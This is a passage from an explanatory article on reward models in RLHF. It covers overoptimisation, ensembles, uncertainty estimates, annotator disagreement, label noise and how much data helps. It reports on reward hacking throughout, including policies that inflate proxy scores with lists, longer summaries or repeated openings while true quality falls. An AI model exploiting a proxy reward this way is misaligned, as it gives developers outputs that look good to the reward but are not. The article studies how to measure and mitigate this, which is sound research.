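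In the earlier example of 1,000 draws, a hundred times as many comparisons would cut the error from 0.5 to 0.05 but raise the chosen response's expected true reward by only 12%, from 2.90 to 3.24. More data would add little beyond that, since a perfect reward model would achieve about the same. The only way to do better is to choose from more responses, and even 10,000 draws with a perfect reward model would give 3.85.

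The theorems by Zhu and colleagues and by Chen and Tan measure how far a policy falls short of a fixed best policy, and this shortfall can shrink quickly towards zero. Aouad and colleagues measure the gain over the reference policy when the amount of optimisation grows with the data. The rarity of excellent responses limits that gain. A developer who always picks the best of 16 responses will therefore get most of the benefit of better labels before the dataset becomes very large, while very large datasets matter more to a developer who wants to optimise harder.

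The normal distribution is an approximation. Aouad and colleagues found that the gold scores for each of the four prompts they examined had a longer tail on the low side. They leave other reward distributions, human labels and actual policy training to future work.

### What a simulated labeller leaves out

A gold model with random noise is still much more regular than a group of people. In the noisy condition, every label came from the same reward function, and the flips were independent and fell mostly on close pairs. These errors average out as labels accumulate, unlike an annotator's personal habits, and a single reward function can't represent disagreement about what makes a good answer. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), from Google DeepMind, uses the same kind of simulated noise with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

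A labeller that is too consistent can even hide overoptimisation. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, compared three sources of labels: crowdworkers, a single GPT-4 prompt, and a pool of 13 simulated annotators with a quarter of their labels flipped. GPT-4 matched the majority view of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did. Yet policies trained on its labels did not get worse as optimisation continued, while those trained on labels from the crowdworkers or the noisy pool improved and then got worse. Someone who tested only with GPT-4 would have concluded that optimising for much longer was safe.

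Inconsistent labels can't be the only cause of the decline, because the gold model that Gao and colleagues used was perfectly consistent and its scores still fell. However, many of their proxies were far smaller than the gold model, and they drew up to 60,000 responses, compared with the AlpacaFarm team's 1,024. With enough optimisation, either inconsistent labels or a weak proxy can probably cause the decline on its own.

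The gold model also makes mistakes. Aouad and colleagues used one trained on the data described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which consists of about 40,000 comparisons by human annotators and excludes outlying labels and pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. The model scored 73.7% on JudgeBench, a test for models that judge other models' answers. It therefore has its own sampling error and biases, and the largest proxy dataset contained over seven times as many comparisons as its training data. Under this design, a proxy counts as better if it reproduces the gold model's mistakes more closely.

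The sponge riddle provides an example of such a mistake. Among 30,000 draws, the answer the proxy scored highest was a pothole, described as a weakness that lets water in and damages the surface. The gold model scored this answer 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48. Gao and colleagues call this gap between what the labels reward and what people want the main limitation of their study. They add that reward models may resemble one another, in which case a proxy might learn a gold model's preferences more easily than a person's.

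Conclusions can also change with the choice of gold model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32B gold judge on pairs of Reddit stories, with the higher-voted story labelled as preferred. The judge agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then compared proxies that output a verdict immediately with proxies that generate reasoning first. The reasoning proxies agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight settings, policies trained with the immediate-verdict proxies reached higher peak ratings from the gold judge.

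Raychev and colleagues showed a different judge model the best outputs from two of these settings. It preferred the immediate-verdict side in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is consistent with no difference. In one of the two settings, 94% of the stories from the policy that the gold judge rated higher began with the same line.

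## Experiments that train the reward model many times

A researcher with a gold reward model can measure the error in any score. A developer who trains on human labels has no gold model to compare against, but can train the reward model several times and see how much its scores change. Such a set of models is called an ensemble. If its members score a response very differently, most of them must be wrong about it. Agreement doesn't show that they are right, because they may all have made the same mistake.

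### What changes from one run to the next

Training involves chance even when the labels stay the same. Developers usually replace the last layer of a pretrained language model with a randomly initialized one, then train on the comparisons in random order. A number called the seed determines both the initial weights and the order. If models differ only in their seeds, their disagreement reflects the training procedure and may not reflect the sampling error in the labels at all. This is clearest for linear reward models, whose training loss normally has a single minimum. Every seed then leads to the same weights, so the models agree perfectly even if they were trained on far too few labels.

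Researchers resample the labels to make them vary as well. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) gave each comparison a weight of 0 or 2 with equal probability, separately for each ensemble member, so each trained on a random subset of about half the data. In a simple problem, the spread between members matches the sampling error. For one pair with 185 labels, 60% of them for A, the members' estimated reward gaps would have a standard deviation of about 0.15, the same as the standard error calculated earlier. This works only if the labels are independent. If a few annotators supplied all the comparisons, researchers would have to resample annotators instead.

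The random seed alone can change a neural network's results a good deal. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that the scores of five reward models trained with different seeds had a spread of 0.072 on one part of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Five runs with the same seed had a spread of only 0.008, so hardware effects explain little of the variation.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models with identical settings on the same data. The models gave widely varying scores to a single answer about who created Superman. Raw scores can exaggerate this disagreement, though, because they include an arbitrary shift for each prompt. A useful measure of disagreement has to remove that shift.

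### Similar accuracy, different choices

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five runs differed only in the seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on the same preference labels, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task. To keep the reward models' zero points comparable, they added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair.

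The models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, the 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time, for both summaries and chatbot answers and at every model size. Reinforcement learning lowered the rank correlation between the models' scores, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

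Models from the same pretraining run also overrated each other's choices. Models from other runs gave the same responses much lower scores. Some of the error therefore comes from features that the network learned in pretraining, and averaging models with the same features leaves that error in place. The effect on best-of-n was modest but clear. Using the 3-billion-parameter reward models, the chosen summary beat the initial policy's on this share of prompts, according to a larger reward model:

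| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five models from one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Mean of five models from different pretraining runs | 90% |

The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller models, so it may share some of their errors. Judgments by PaLM 2, a separate language model, also favoured ensembles built from different pretraining runs for summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly in best-of-n selection of chatbot answers.

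None of this measures what would happen with a different sample of preferences, because all the models for a task learned from the same labels. In an earlier experiment, which Eisenstein and colleagues describe, Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on non-overlapping parts of a preference dataset, optimised a policy against one, and scored the results with both. Both scores rose, but they diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. The gap between them includes sampling error from the labels, but it may understate the total error because both models came from the same pretraining data.

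### Combining the members' scores

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, also from 2023, compared three ways of turning the members' scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ into one reward:

$$\bar R=\frac1k\sum_i R_i,\qquad \min_i R_i,\qquad \bar R-\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_i(R_i-\bar R)^2.$$

An ensemble's scores can be combined by taking the mean, the worst case, or the mean minus a penalty on the variance. Suppose four members score a response 2 and the fifth scores it −2, while all five score another response 1. The disputed response has the higher mean, 1.2 to 1. Its worst-case score is −2, and its score with a variance penalty of λ = 0.5 is −0.08, so both of these rules rank it below the response on which the members agree.

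The experiment used a gold reward model and an ensemble of five reward models trained with different seeds. Each member was trained on all 46,000 comparisons, because training on less data makes each member worse. Using best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws and clean labels, the ensembles' final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than the average for a single model. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the improvement reached about 75%. With these noisy labels, taking the mean of the members' scores still led to overoptimisation, while the other two rules for combining scores did not.

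In reinforcement learning, the worst case and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered the gold reward as already described. The members were all trained on the same flipped labels, so the ensembles can't have averaged out the label noise as fresh data would. More likely, they helped because the small networks overfitted the noise in different ways.

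The three rules have a common origin. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, imagine an adversary who may shift probability towards low rewards but pays a KL cost for doing so. The resulting reward is

$$-\beta\log\Big(\frac1k\sum_i e^{-R_i/\beta}\Big).$$

It approaches the mean when β is large and the worst case when β is small. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. The disputed response above doesn't have normally distributed scores, and the approximation fails badly for small β:

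| β | Full formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −11.6 |

The last figure is far below any member's score. Hahami and colleagues also point out that a variance estimated from five members has a typical error of 71%, so even a correct formula would be using an inaccurate variance.

Later tests haven't shown much advantage for the more cautious rules for combining an ensemble's rewards. With human preference labels, Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the mean usually performed best or close to it, while taking the worst case performed worse than the alternatives. Under reinforcement learning, overoptimisation persisted for many ensembles whose members came from a single pretraining run, and occasionally for those whose members came from different runs.

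Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, tested several rules for combining the scores of five existing evaluator models from three families. Each rule chose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics test problems. The mean picked a correct answer to 12 problems, the best single evaluator to 9, and the other rules to between 11 and 13. A perfect evaluator would have picked a correct answer to 44. No rule was reliably better than the mean, but only 3% of the generated answers were correct, which makes small differences hard to detect. The mean beat the typical single evaluator by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

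### Cheaper estimates from one pretrained network

Several full-sized reward models are expensive to train and run. Most recent methods keep one pretrained network and vary a small part of it. *RewardUQ* compares four of them:

- **Several heads.** Twenty small networks read the same embedding, a frozen language model's features for a prompt and response. The mean of their scores is the reward, and the standard deviation is the uncertainty.
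- **Several adapters.** Eight members each adjust the language model through a small set of extra weights, a technique called LoRA. Their features can therefore differ as well as their heads.
- **Dropout.** A DPO policy supplies the reward. Randomly switching off parts of its final embedding in 20 different patterns produces 20 estimates.
- **Bayesian last layer.** A single linear head has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one best setting.

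The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports earlier work in which ensembles of adapters did better than ensembles of linear heads. This fits the finding about pretraining, since adapters let the ensemble members differ more.

The Bayesian method starts by assuming that the weights are normally distributed around zero. It then finds the weights that best fit the labels and uses the curvature of the loss there to approximate the remaining uncertainty, a step known as the Laplace approximation. For a response with embedding $z$, the standard deviation of the reward is

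$$\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z},\qquad H=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\Delta z_i\Delta z_i^\top+\lambda I,$$

where $\Delta z_i$ is the difference between the two embeddings in comparison $i$. The sum is the Fisher information from the earlier theory, and the last term comes from the starting assumption. Unlike an ensemble that varies only the seed, this method estimates the sampling error in the labels, though it treats the embeddings as fixed and correct.

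*RewardUQ* omits the factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ to save computation. Since the factor is at most one quarter, omitting it at least halves the estimated uncertainty wherever the labels outweigh the starting assumption. The study then multiplies this estimate by a fixed constant. Its intervals can rank responses by uncertainty, but they are not 95% confidence intervals.

### How *RewardUQ* grades uncertainty

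The study counts a prediction as confident if the intervals for the two responses don't overlap. With $a$ for accuracy, $CT$ for the share of all comparisons that are confident and correct, and $CF$ for the share that are confident and wrong, the main score is

$$\frac{CT}{a+0.2(1-a)}-\frac{CF}{(1-a)+0.2a}.$$

A model that is right on 80% of comparisons and always confident scores 0.40. An equally accurate model that is confidently right on 50% and confidently wrong on 4% scores 0.48, because it is not confident on most of the comparisons it gets wrong.

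*RewardUQ* also measures calibration, or how well predicted probabilities match the labels. It groups similar predictions and compares each group's average with the share of labels that agree. If a group's predictions average 70% but only 60% of the labels agree, the group contributes an error of 10 percentage points. A similar measure for the intervals counts only violations of their upper and lower limits. An interval from 0% to 100% would score perfectly, so this measure means little without the confidence rates.

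The Bayesian last layer had the highest score in most settings, but several heads scored higher on UltraFeedback, a public set of about 62,000 comparisons. The choice of starting network mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that freeze the network did much better when it was already a reward model than when it was a general language model. Adapters and dropout were less sensitive to this choice because they train more of the network. Larger models brought diminishing improvements, which the study attributes to overconfidence.

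Starting from a reward model helps partly because it has already been trained on more labels. The reward models that *RewardUQ* started from had trained on about 26 million preference pairs, roughly 420 times the size of UltraFeedback. The uncertainty estimates from a frozen network don't include any sampling error left over from those pairs.

Calibration can vary widely between reward models. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an average calibration error of 26.7% for a 32-billion-parameter baseline and 10.6% for a model that predicts a distribution over quality ratings. Further training reduced the second model's error to 5.2%. These figures are based on scores grouped as bad, normal or good, so they aren't directly comparable with *RewardUQ*'s, which were mostly below 10%.

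A reward model can be well calibrated even if its probabilities don't help identify which predictions are wrong. If a model gave its preferred response a 60% probability in every pair and was right 60% of the time, its calibration error would be zero, but its right and wrong predictions would all have the same probability.

### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction builds intervals from a model's past errors, without assumptions about how the model works. Suppose a developer sets aside 1,000 responses with known ratings, predicts each rating, and sorts the errors by size. The developer then adds the 901st smallest error to any new prediction and subtracts it to get the ends of the interval. If the new response comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking, so its true rating falls within the interval with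 a probability of at least 901/1,001, just over 90%.

This version gives every response an interval of the same width. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead train a network to predict quantiles, such as the ratings that a response has a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of falling below. They use held-back ratings to set how many of the gaps between neighbouring quantiles the interval must include, so the interval is wider when the quantiles are farther apart.

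The 90% guarantee holds on average over responses like those set aside. In the earlier example where 1% of responses had unusually large errors, the intervals could miss the true rating for all of that 1% and still cover 99% overall. Best-of-n with many draws would select those responses. The intervals are also meant to contain a single rating, not the average that many raters would give, so their width includes disagreement between raters, which more data won't remove.

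### Using the estimates to train a policy

Pan and colleagues designed their intervals for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates several responses to a prompt and standardises their rewards within the group. In their example, a user asks for a brief tip, and the reward model scores four answers, giving a concise one 8 points and a long, repetitive one 20. The mean score is 9, so the standardised rewards for these two answers are −0.15 and +1.66, and training would discourage the concise answer and strongly encourage the long one.

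Their method converts each interval's width into a noise variance $s_i^2$. It subtracts the group's average noise variance from the variance of the rewards to estimate the true variance $v$, standardises with $v$, and multiplies each result by

$$\frac{v}{v+s_i^2}.$$

The reweighting deals with only part of the problem. If the noise variance is 100 for the long answer and 1 for the others, the long answer's standardised reward drops to about 0.40. But the concise answer's reward also falls slightly, to −0.22, because the group mean still includes the full inflated 20 points.

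Pan and colleagues say in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but they report results for predictions on fixed test sets and leave broader tests of policy training to future work. On the half of the UltraFeedback test responses where each method was most confident, their method had a mean squared error of 0.383 and a standard ensemble had 0.473. An ordinary model had an error of 1.481 on a random half. Each method makes its own predictions, so the comparison doesn't separate how accurate the predictions are from how well the method identifies which ones to trust.

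Banerjee and colleagues trained policies with a KL penalty multiplied, for each response, by the ensemble's variance. This discourages large changes in the probability of responses whose reward is uncertain. For each combination of language model and reward source, they trained 80 policies this way and 80 with the ordinary penalty. The true reward varied less among the policies trained with the variance-weighted penalty. In the ensemble experiment, another model supplied that true reward.

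In a toy problem with three responses and known error variances, the same variance-aware approach reduced the chance of ending up worse than the starting policy from 39% to 0.15%. Real ensembles have to estimate those variances, and with ten members the typical error in a variance estimate is still 47%. Some of the extra consistency may also come from the policy moving less from its starting point. In the theoretical comparison by Banerjee and colleagues, the variance-aware policy can't move outside the region that the ordinary policy can reach.

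*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) used three reward models trained on resampled data to study policies that train first on a fixed dataset and then with online reinforcement learning. A more cautious first stage, which kept the policy closer to the reference policy, could increase reward hacking in the second stage, once the policy reached responses outside the reward models' training data.

### When all the members are wrong together

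All these uses of an ensemble assume that disagreement is large wherever the error is large. Gleave and Irving tested this by training a model on a full set of summary comparisons and treating its predicted probabilities as the true preference rates. They drew new labels from those probabilities and trained ensembles on a subset. They could then compare each prediction's actual error with the disagreement between ensemble members.

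The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36, so disagreement explained no more than about 13% of the variation in the errors' ranks. Larger models and larger ensembles helped modestly, and resampling the labels made no significant difference. Yet the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated. Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model, and experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues later supported this explanation.

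Afrin and Shihab give the algebra behind the problem. Suppose the error of member $j$ is $c+u_j$, where $c$ is common to all $J$ members and the $u_j$ are independent with equal variance. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean})=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}]=\frac{J-1}{J}\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

The common error $c$ doesn't affect how much the members disagree. With five members, a standard deviation of 1 for $c$ and 0.5 for each $u_j$, the members' scores would typically spread by about 0.45. Treating their errors as independent would suggest an error of about 0.22 in their mean, but the actual error is 1.02.

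No calculation on the scores alone can detect an error that every member of the ensemble shares, because adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Detecting a shared error requires outside evidence, such as new human judgements or answers that a program can check.

Common errors also limit the value of adding members. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, then $J$ members are worth

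$$\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four evaluators were worth about 1.5, which corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.56. At that correlation, no number of evaluators would be worth more than 1.8. The estimate is uncertain because another model stood in for the true quality. Independent noise in that model looks like an error common to all the evaluators, while any mistake it shares with them goes unnoticed.

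One source of error shared by all the reward models in an ensemble is bias in the labels, such as raters' preference for longer answers. Every model learns this bias, and resampling the same labels does little to change it.

Ensemble members also share errors where the labels provide no information. Suppose the members learn from responses of up to 200 words that each extra 100 words adds about 1 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between members. If the true benefit stops at 200 words, a 1,000-word response should get 2 points for length. The members would give it about 10, with a standard deviation of only 0.5. Taking the lowest of five scores would reduce this to about 9.4, and a variance penalty with λ = 0.5 would reduce it only to about 9.9. A Bayesian last layer that assumes the same linear relationship would have the same problem.

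Eisenstein and colleagues found this pattern in trained policies. In their preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected chatbot answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble of reward models from different pretraining runs, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Policies trained against the individual reward models changed in similar ways, so the ensemble had little disagreement to penalise.

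## Studies of human labels: disagreement, noise and dataset size

An ensemble can't reveal an error that all its members learned from the same labels. A direct way to look for such errors is to have several people label the same pair. They often disagree, and how much the disagreement harms a reward model depends on its cause. Careless mistakes average out as labels accumulate. One annotator's habits average out only as more annotators are added. Differences in values don't average out, however many labels or annotators there are.

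### How often annotators agree

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Two labellers who judged the same pair picked the same summary 72% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The team had trained the labellers, monitored their answers and dismissed the weakest. The researchers agreed with one another about as often, 73% of the time on the subset they checked. Ouyang and colleagues measured almost the same rate, 72.6%, among the contractors who labelled the InstructGPT data.

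Agreement was lower in Anthropic's early dataset of about 162,000 comparisons, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a model and at each turn picked the more helpful of two replies, or in some tasks the more harmful. The team checked the workers' writing but not their labels, guessing that people who write well also judge well. It later found that workers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time.

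Newer datasets have several labels for every pair. MultiPref (2024) has two from experts and two from ordinary crowdworkers. Jha (2026) found in *Whose Gold* that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs. This rate is much higher than the older figures but not directly comparable with them. MultiPref lets annotators call a tie, and about 26% of its labels are ties according to *ResponseRank*, whereas Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons where either person was indifferent.

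*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, a dataset from NVIDIA. Weighted kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, and it penalises large disagreements most. HelpSteer2's successor, HelpSteer3-Preference, has a kappa of 0.89, but Wang and colleagues calculated this after removing some of the disagreement. They collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped pairs where even those three differed widely.

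This kind of filtering can produce agreement even when the labels are random. If five people each flip a coin to choose between A and B, at least three must match, so the three most similar labels always agree perfectly. The effect is weaker on the six-point scale that HelpSteer3-Preference uses, but its kappa still doesn't measure how often two annotators would agree.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | Agreement |
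|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 64,832 | At least 21 | 72% between labellers |
| InstructGPT | At least 200,000, from rankings | About 40 | 73% between labellers |
| Anthropic | About 162,000 | About 20 people supplied most labels | 63% between workers and researchers |
| MultiPref | 10,461, with four labels each | 227 | 50% between experts, counting ties |
| HelpSteer2 | About 12,000, with three to five labels each | About 1,000 | Kappa 0.39 before filtering |
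| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476, with three to five labels each | Over 6,400 | Kappa 0.89 after filtering |

### The highest accuracy a reward model can reach

Disagreement among raters limits how well any reward model can predict a new label. If a share $p$ of raters prefers response A to response B, two independent raters agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. The best possible reward model always predicts the majority's choice, so it matches a new label with probability $p$ or $1-p$, whichever is larger.

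Suppose every pair is equally lopsided and the overall agreement rate is $a$. Solving for $p$ gives a maximum accuracy of

$$\frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2},$$

which is 83% when agreement is 72%. The same agreement could also come from a dataset where raters are unanimous on 44% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. The best possible accuracy would then be only 72%. Any other mixture of pairs gives a maximum somewhere between these two figures, so a reward model that matches the agreement rate between people may still have up to 11 points to gain.

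Stiennon and colleagues found that a single label agreed with a researcher's choice 72% of the time, and the majority of three labels agreed 77% of the time. Assuming that researchers and labellers have the same preferences, the majority would have agreed 78% of the time if labellers split in the same proportion on every pair, and only 72% if every pair were either unanimous or evenly split. The measured rates therefore narrow the range, implying a maximum accuracy of at least about 80%. This estimate is rough because both rates come from limited samples.

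### What random flips cost

Suppose annotators record the opposite of their preference on a random share $e$ of labels, perhaps because they misclick or stop reading. If a share $p$ of them prefers A, the share of labels for A becomes

$$q=\tfrac12+(1-2e)\big(p-\tfrac12\big).$$

If each label is flipped at random with probability $e$, the expected split between the two responses moves closer to even by a factor of $1-2e$. When the pair was already close, the chance variation in the labels hardly changes. Standard error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so making up for the flips takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels. Lopsided pairs need even more, because flips also make their labels more variable.

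| Labels flipped | Extra labels needed, close pair | Extra labels needed, 90/10 pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times as many | 2.6 times as many |
| 25% | 4 times | 9 times |
| 30% | 6 times | 16 times |
| 40% | 25 times | 68 times |

Flips also distort the fitted rewards. With 25% flips, even a pair on which everyone agrees gets a 75/25 split, which corresponds to a reward gap of only 1.1. Small gaps shrink by about half, and a gap of 4 shrinks by about three quarters. Collecting more labels does not correct this distortion if the training loss ignores the flips.

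Noise-robust versions of DPO, and of ordinary reward-model training, correct the loss. If $\ell(y^+\succ y^-)$ is the usual loss on the recorded label and $\ell(y^-\succ y^+)$ the loss on the opposite label, they minimise

$$\frac{(1-e)\,\ell(y^+\succ y^-)-e\,\ell(y^-\succ y^+)}{1-2e}.$$

With $e=0.25$, the corrected loss is 1.5 times the usual loss minus half the loss on the opposite label. Averaged over the random flips, it equals the loss on clean labels, which removes the distortion. It doesn't recover the information lost to the flips, so a close pair still needs four times as many labels as it would without them. The developer also has to estimate the flip rate $e$, which should not include all disagreement, because under the Bradley–Terry model 40% of labels on a 60/40 pair are expected to go against the majority even without flips.

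### Adding noise to real datasets

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped random labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the altered data. They concluded that performance holds up until 30–40% of labels are wrong, but with 30% flipped, the models kept only 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy. A model that peaks at 70% accuracy would fall to between 55% and 66.5%, and the lower figure is barely better than guessing.

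Still, most of the models lost little accuracy, even though flipping 30% of the labels should have the same effect as cutting their number by a factor of at least six. This is probably because accuracy depends so weakly on the amount of data. Each doubling of the summarisation data added about 1.1 points of accuracy, so a sixfold cut, which is about 2.6 halvings, would lower accuracy there by only about 3 points.

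Accuracy also depends only on which response scores higher. As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, but most stayed on the correct side of it. That shift would still affect a policy trained with a KL penalty, because such a policy depends on the size of the reward gap. In the earlier experiments with a gold reward model, flipping a quarter of the labels noticeably harmed the policies.

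Labeling errors in real preference data are not spread at random, and they are difficult to find. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data, changing only the order of the examples. On about 25% of the training pairs, the models on average gave the rejected response a higher score. Some of these labels are plainly wrong. In one pair, the prompt asked how to study for a test efficiently, and the worker chose the reply "That's a tough one" over one that gave several sensible strategies.

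The 25% is not an error rate, because if 75% of raters prefer the better response in every pair, a perfect reward model disagrees with 25% of individual labels even if every rater is careful. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also trained a separate model on each of the lowest-scoring tenths of the data. The models trained on the bottom two tenths did worse than chance on held-out pairs, and flipping those labels improved the results. Both results would occur whether the labels were mistakes or minority opinions, but flipping minority opinions makes the data look more unanimous than people are.

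Stiennon and colleagues had less success with filtering. Removing labels that annotators were unsure about generally lowered the reward model's accuracy, and leaving out workers who often disagreed with others did not help.

### Fifty thousand labels from forty people

The flip calculation assumes that the labels are independent. If an annotator likes bullet points, that taste affects all their labels, so their thousandth label adds little new information about it. *From Social to Individuals* (2018), a paper on combining crowdsourced preferences, models such tastes by letting each annotator deviate from a common preference by a random amount.

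Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect. Suppose each annotator gives $m$ labels, and any two labels from the same annotator have correlation ρ. Each label is then correlated with $m-1$ others, which multiplies the variance of an average over all the labels by

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With 50,000 labels from 40 people, $m$ is 1,250. If ρ = 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 1,249 × 0.02, or about 26, and the effective sample size is 50,000/26, or about 1,900. The standard error of an evenly split preference is then 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.2 if the labels were independent.

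A correlation as small as 0.02 results if people choose the longer answer half the time on average and their personal rates typically differ from that average by 7 percentage points. The 0.02 is an assumption for illustration, not a measurement from any of these datasets.

More labels from the same people would hardly help. Doubling the total to 100,000 would raise the effective sample size only to about 1,960, and no number of labels from this group could raise it above 40/0.02, or 2,000. Spreading the original 50,000 labels over 80 people would raise it to about 3,700.

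The calculation also assumes the following:

- Everyone gives the same number of labels. If a few people give most of them, the effective sample size is smaller.
- The annotators are a random sample of the people whose preferences matter. Otherwise there is also a bias that the design effect doesn't measure.
- Different annotators' labels are independent, so they don't share instructions or a chat room that pushes them towards the same answers.
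- The goal is to estimate one average preference, such as how much people like long answers.

The last assumption matters most for reward models, because ρ differs between features. It may be close to zero for whether an answer is on topic, which nearly everyone judges alike, and much larger for humour or political tone. A dataset from 40 people could therefore determine some parts of the reward well and others poorly.

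Labeling was especially concentrated in Anthropic's early dataset, where Bai and colleagues found that roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data. For a preference with ρ = 0.02, labels from 20 people are equivalent to at most 1,000 independent labels, no matter how many each person provides.

To test how much reward models depend on who labelled the training data, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for labellers in the training groups and 69.6% for the others. The drop of about 3 points is modest, but the same company had hired all the labellers and given them the same instructions, so the public's preferences may differ more from those of the training labellers.

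*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries, or about 65 each. With ρ = 0.02 and equal shares, its effective sample size would be about 100,000. It would then have over 50 times as much information about an average preference as the example with 40 people, with under five times as many labels. Spreading the same number of labels over even more people would make it harder to learn what any one person wants.

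### How much more human data helps

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of model size raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, another 5 points would take 23 times as much data, or about 1.5 million comparisons. Bai and colleagues also found that accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the dataset's size. Disagreement between people limits how high accuracy can go.

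Shen and colleagues found that each doubling of the data brought gains of 2.4 to 4.7 points on SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and smaller gains on other datasets. Larger models gained less from each doubling, presumably because they had already learned more of the relevant features in pretraining. Shen and colleagues also mention that the developers of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, still saw improvement at 2.9 million comparisons.

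These curves measure accuracy on new pairs from the same source. On RewardBench, a benchmark with several kinds of task, increasing the dataset's size often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. Training on 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF gave better results on safety than training on 140,000 from Anthropic's data. Adding labels of the wrong kind reduces sampling error, but the model still learns a different reward from the one the developer wanted.

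Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, improved a reward model trained on mismatched data by learning how much weight to give each vote. They had 155,577 votes from users of a public chatbot site and wanted a reward model for science, mathematics and coding, so they learned the weights from 6,796 carefully labelled pairs in those fields. The loss on separate test pairs was 0.578, which was 15% lower than with equal weights. The loss with equal weights must therefore have been about 0.68, and guessing gives 0.69, so their small model had learned almost nothing about the target fields from the equally weighted votes.

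There is much less evidence on how policies improve with more human labels. Stiennon and colleagues did test the effect of optimising a policy too hard, by training policies against a reward model fitted to about 47,000 comparisons, with KL penalties of different strengths. People then compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Mild optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. This matches the pattern found with gold reward models and confirms it with human judges, but the experiment doesn't separate sampling error from biases such as the reward model's tendency to score long summaries higher.

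Newer human data is scarce partly because it is expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data company at about $500,000, and says that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

### New pairs or more labels per pair

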